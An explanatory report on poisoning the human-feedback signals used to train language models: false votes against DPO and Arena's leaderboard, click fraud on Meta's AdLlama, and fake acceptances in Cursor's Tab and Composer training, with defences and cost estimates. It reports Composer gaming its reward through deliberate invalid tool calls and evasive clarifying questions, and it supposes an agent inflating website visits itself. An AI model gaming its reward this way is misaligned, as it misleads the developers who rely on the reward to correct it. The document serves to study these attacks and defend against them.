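
A lab can estimate which votes would do the most harm if they were false, even though it may not be able to tell which ones are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows that in a simplified version of DPO, each comparison pushes the model by an amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. Reversing the vote changes that push by a fixed amount, which anyone with the data can calculate before training. An attacker then has to find a set of votes whose reversals add up to the desired change.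 If that change were 10 and no single vote could contribute more than 0.2, the attacker would have to reverse at least 50 votes.

The same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), turned this into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume that at most K votes are false, a limit much like the corruption budget C in the pricing and ranking algorithms. They remove the K comparisons whose answers differ most, whichever answer won. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

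This limits the influence of the remaining false votes, but it also discards honest comparisons, often ones in which the answers were easiest to tell apart. The guarantee is also weakest for rare subjects, where the 50-vote attack is most effective. The method limits the average push across all the data, and its bound on the change in the model grows when few comparisons involve a particular feature of the answers. An attack on a rare subject could therefore reverse the preferred answer without breaking the guarantee.

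Another option is to score answers by a fixed rule instead of by votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside votes to falsify. A program can check a calculation or run a piece of code, but it can't check in the same way whether a letter of condolence is kind.

Discarding votes would also lose information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users notice things that language models miss. For example, only the user may know whether a repair suggested by a chatbot stopped the tap from dripping.

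### No documented vote campaign

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of coordinated false votes changing a deployed chatbot. The GPT-4o update involved real votes, and users later saved GPT-4o by protesting openly. The false-vote attacks described here all took place in experiments.

This absence is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen. Outsiders cannot see the votes a company collects or compare its chatbot with a version trained without them. If a chatbot began recommending a slightly worse library for a programming task, its users would have no reason to suspect the votes rather than some other change in an update.

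In their public statements, the labs have treated votes mainly as a source of flattery. OpenAI's two accounts from 2025 do not discuss fake votes, and Meta's researchers mention hostile feedback only briefly. It is harder to find statements from 2026 about how the labs use votes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for using its models in covert influence campaigns. This shows that OpenAI can identify some coordinated accounts, though the campaigns concerned what the accounts wrote and not how they voted. (The next section covers rewards from clicks, accepted code and public model rankings.)

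### Account checks and limits per user

The simplest defence against one determined user is a limit on how many of their votes count. Suppose one account cast all 50 false votes in the first row of the table. If the lab counted at most five votes per account on any subject, B would have 85 votes and A would stay ahead with 120. The attacker would need nine accounts to cast the 41 votes that would put B ahead. For the limit to work, the lab would have to recognise when differently worded prompts are about the same subject.

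With such a limit, the cost of an attack depends mainly on the cost of accounts. Some evidence comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate each other's fact-checking notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates that one attack on it costs $30.50, including $30 to maintain the accounts.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes a rule for Community Notes that gives new accounts no weight, and a lab could do the same with chatbot ratings. In simulations of the existing Community Notes system, however, up to 20 coordinated established accounts could get 67% of pending notes published, compared with about 70% for the same number of new accounts. Under such a rule, attackers would have to wait for their accounts to age or buy older ones, but they could still manipulate the ratings.

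Reusing the accounts saves money but makes them easier to catch. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first look for unusual patterns in the ratings, then score accounts to identify which ones took part. When each manipulating account took part only once, its score was no different from an ordinary account's. When the same false ratings came from heavily reused accounts, a manipulating account scored higher than an ordinary one about 80% of the time. An attacker with 50 accounts and one target would probably escape detection, but a company that sold votes to many customers would find that harder.

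*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies training rules under which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Its definition applies to one rater at a time, with the others' reports held fixed, so it does not cover a person who controls 50 raters.

### Paid raters and tests before release

A lab can also ask paid raters to judge some of the same answers. If users prefer B by 130 to 120 but 45 of 50 raters prefer A, the lab has good reason to look at who voted. It has to choose carefully which subjects to check, because a random sample of 1,000 of the million votes would have only about a 22% chance of including even one vote on the subject in the example. It would be better to sample from every subject, or to start with those where votes have suddenly changed.

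Disagreement between users and raters does not prove fraud, because users may know something the raters do not. Paid raters are also an imperfect standard. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and often explained why the rejected answer was better.

The result also depends on which rater judges which answer. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated a study in which 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot responses. They used people's past judgments to choose who judged which response, and every judgment was honest. In one test, this raised the share of new responses that the resulting model marked as unsafe to 72%, from 16% under neutral assignments. In another, the share rose only from zero to 5%. Everyone judged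 the same number of responses throughout, so limiting the number of judgments per person would not have prevented the shift. In a similar test with video ratings, setting some of the assignments by a neutral rule reduced the shift.

Tests before release are the last chance to catch the problem, but general tests can easily miss it. OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery, and the knowledge test used by Hillel and colleagues missed the imaginary animal. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the chatbot's answers to the kinds of prompts it was trained on, because harmful behaviour may appear only there. To check for the effects of false votes, a lab could give the old and new versions the prompts that received votes, including those on rare subjects, and examine the answers that changed most.

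If a lab discovers the damage after release, it can remove everything the model learned from the false votes by restoring the previous version. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made it flatter users. A shop cannot reset its customers' behaviour so easily after false clicks. The lab would still need to discard votes that users cast on the altered answers, or the next version could learn from them. It would also have to notice the change. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within days because it affected conversations on almost any subject, but a false preference on a subject with 200 votes could remain through many updates.

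## Clicks, code acceptances and public votes as rewards for language models

Few chatbot users rate answers, but everyone who sees an ad either clicks it or doesn't, and everyone who sees a suggested line of code either accepts it or doesn't. Training on these reactions gives a developer far more data than training on thumbs-up votes, with no extra effort from users, but programs can produce the same reactions.

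### An ad writer trained on click rates

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's written ad, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on the click rates of past ads.

The researchers used human-written ads that advertisers had run with several texts but the same image and target audience. Any difference in click rate between two texts for the same ad should come from the wording or from chance. The researchers kept texts with at least 2,000 views, formed about seven million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train AdLlama. When AdLlama's training went on too long, the reward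 model's scores kept rising but AdLlama's texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a few human judgments to pick an earlier version of AdLlama.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that imitated well-written ads. The AdLlama group's click rate was roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the other group, a relative increase of 6.7%. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, so they seem to have liked its suggestions.

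The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal. The trial also measured clicks rather than purchases, so it could not show whether AdLlama's ads led to more sales.

### What automated clicks would teach it

Bots that click at random would do AdLlama little harm. Suppose two texts for the same ad have 2,000 views each, with 66 clicks for text A (3.3%) and 62 for text B (3.1%). If 20 bots click each text, A still leads. Five false clicks on B alone would put it ahead, with 67 clicks in 2,005 views. But even without bots, if 3.3% and 3.1% are the true rates, chance will put the worse text ahead in about a third of such pairs. Random errors largely cancel out over millions of pairs.

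Clicks that favour particular words don't cancel out. For example, a price-tracking program might follow every ad that mentions a discount. Suppose the word "discount" doesn't affect people's choices, so texts that contain it win half their pairs. If the program's clicks decide 5% of those pairs, these texts will win 52.5% of the time, and the reward model will score them 0.10 higher for containing the word. The real differences between texts are also small. Meta's reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, and a predicted win rate of 57% corresponds to a score difference of 0.28.

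AdLlama would then suggest "discount" too often. Advertisers approve every version before it runs, so they could reject a text that promised a discount they did not offer. They would be less likely to notice accurate wording that interested no one.

One of the main motives for click fraud is also absent on Facebook's own pages, because no outside website owner earns money from the clicks. Jiang and colleagues do not report testing how automated clicks affect the model.

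AdLlama's developers trained it in a single round, on ads that people had written. They suggest that later versions could also learn from the results of AI-written ads, which would create a feedback loop. If the model used "discount" more often, a price-tracking program that clicks on ads containing that word would find more ads to click, and the new click rates would seem to confirm that the word works.

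### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, already trains on the results of its own models' suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

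0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and other factors.

The Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. It used this method to produce a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

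The simplified reward also shows how many false reactions it would take to change what the model does.

| Suggestion | Times shown | Accepted | Total reward | False reactions needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1,000 | 200 | −50 | 67 acceptances |
| Good | 1,000 | 300 | +50 | 201 rejections |

Promoting a poor suggestion takes fewer false reactions than suppressing a good one, because an acceptance counts three times as much as a rejection. But real users can correct the first mistake by rejecting the poor suggestion, while a suppressed good suggestion tends to stay hidden, like a product low in a ranking.

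### Composer's five-hour updates

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and edit a whole project. Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding tasks, but it is harder to simulate users accurately than to simulate their computers. Cursor therefore also turns real users' responses into rewards, and it can release an updated model every five hours after checking it against standard coding tests.

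In a comparison with real users, edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It sometimes has to call a tool, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began to respond with clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less frequent and changed the reward.

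Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this behaviour more of a risk but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users who need working code will object. Neither exploit involved fake users, though. The argument depends on people who want the work done, and a bot that accepts every edit will not object.

### How exposed a coding assistant is

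A script can click on an open website without identifying itself, but the operator of a coding assistant can link each acceptance to an account, count only feedback from paying customers and check whether the code still runs. Neither of Cursor's two write-ups describes checks for fake users, so it is unclear how many of these protections Cursor uses.

Checking that the code runs would stop a false user from promoting suggestions that break a program, but not from promoting insecure code that runs. Hillel and colleagues found such code relatively easy to reinforce with false votes. An attacker could also copy a working public project to make an account look genuine.

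Cursor's frequent updates to Composer make late detection more harmful. If Cursor discovered a group of fake accounts after a week, it could already have updated the model 33 times. Reverting to an older version would also undo that week's genuine improvements.

Acceptances may increasingly come from other AI agents. Suppose a programmer lets an agent supervise Composer, and the agent approves 90% of a certain kind of edit, while people would approve only 20%. Under the Tab model's simplified reward, these edits would become worth showing once the agent made just over 7% of the decisions about them. If the agent never returned to the code, the edits in its projects would also appear to have lasted.

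An agent's acceptance could be better evidence than a person's if the agent ran the tests and read the results before approving. But an agent that uses the same model as Composer might make the same mistakes. In October 2026, Arena, which ranks AI models, published research on AI judges' preference for their own answers and found that these judges vote differently from people. A developer could record whether a person or an agent accepted each edit, and give an agent's approval more weight when it comes with test results.

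### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena's rankings come from public votes. The site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a score R and predicts how often one model will beat another. On a scale borrowed from chess, the chance that A beats B is

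1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)].

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%. Chatbot reward models use the same formula with different units, and Meta's reward model for ads also uses it. The site's software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

The formula can compare models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and C beats B in 55 of 100. A scores 70 points more than B, and C scores 35 points more than B, so A ranks above C. If B wins ten more votes against A, A's lead over B shrinks to 32 points and C moves into first place, even though none of those ten votes involved C.

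A given number of false votes changes a model's score less when the model already has many votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes against average opponents, 50 false wins raise its score by about 17 points, compared with about a third of a point if it has won half of 50,000.

### How many false votes would move a model

Two studies from January 2025 used offline copies of Arena's records, with about 1.7 million past votes, to estimate how many false votes would change a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that 3,127 false votes would lift the fifth-placed model to first. The second-placed model would need 696, and the lowest-ranked model could rise four places with 381.

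*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank, because every vote affects all the scores. In one demonstration, false votes raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

The gap between the studies is larger than it appears from these numbers, because the studies count votes differently. Visitors can't choose which models answer, so casting the 3,127 votes in the first study took about 206,000 prompts. Min and colleagues count every prompt as a vote. If a site limited each account to 50 prompts, a campaign like the one in the first study would need more than 4,000 accounts.

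Both groups of researchers warned the site in 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on repeated use and checks for suspicious voting, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. It worked with the first group on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA. That group estimated that an attack would have cost about $440 without any defences.

The same researchers tested a way to catch false voters who follow the public ranking to imitate ordinary opinion. If the site publishes slightly altered scores, these voters copy the errors and become easier to identify, but everyone else sees a less accurate ranking.

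In early 2025 the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated it and profited from bets on the result, but the claim is unconfirmed. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* reports about $1.95 million in trades on two prediction markets for the top model of November 2026. A manipulator could win only part of that, and would need other people to take the opposite side of the bet.

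### From the leaderboard to training data

Developers also use Arena to improve their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons and estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

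Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. When the data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts. This shows that the data helps with the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write. The researchers regard such gains as a sign of overfitting to the site rather than general improvement in the models.

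A developer could also gain an advantage without training on the data, because the site let some companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

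The version of Llama 4 that Meta publicised in April 2025 reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the publicly released model lacked this version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The votes came from real people, so this is an example of Goodhart's law, not synthetic activity.

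Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says that a score based on votes cast before a model's release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that lists a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, which Singh and colleagues wanted the site to prohibit or limit. Arena also still gives developers conversations from those tests to help improve their models.

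Arena has now used its votes directly as a reward. In October 2026 it described training image generators on five million votes, combined with scores for meeting written criteria. This moved one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on the site's live ranking of image generators. Arena used the same kind of vote to train the model and to evaluate it, as in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

False votes meant to raise a model's rank could also affect other developers' training. In the first study's example, the fifth-placed model had 47,703 genuine votes. If it had won half of them, the 3,127 false votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 53%. A reward model trained on these records would learn to favour that model's style slightly more than people do, and a chatbot trained with that reward model might imitate the style.

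### The argument for real-world rewards

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for learning from results instead of experts' opinions. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human text and ratings limit what an AI system can achieve. If an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't learn to prefer a better plan that the expert underrates.

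"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded rewards", which measure what happens after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. Human opinions can count too, if they come from experience. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

The AdLlama trial supports part of this argument, because a model trained on what people clicked attracted more clicks than one trained to imitate good ads. But the essay lists visits, likes and sales as possible rewards alongside energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A like is grounded only if it comes from someone who saw the post and liked it, and click farms sell fake likes in bulk. Carbon dioxide sensors can also be faulty or tampered with, but their readings can't be bought from a click farm.

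An agent rewarded for visits to a shop's website might produce them itself. If it can open web pages, loading the site repeatedly may be the quickest way to reach 1,000 visits. Composer's deliberate tool errors were a similar shortcut. Profit is harder to inflate this way, because an agent that buys its own goods has to pay for them. A profit figure can still mislead if it counts sales before customers return the goods, or leaves out costs that someone else pays.

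Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong and suggest letting users correct them. A fitness assistant might start by rewarding the number of steps, then adjust the reward when its user reports exhaustion. A small amount of feedback could guide a great deal of automatic learning this way. They add that people also set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, but that this does not guarantee success.

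This correction works well when the assistant serves one person who feels the consequences. It is less secure when a system combines feedback from millions of accounts, because fake accounts can influence both the reward and the complaints meant to correct it. A developer could accept complaints only from people it knows to be real, even if the main reward comes from all accounts.
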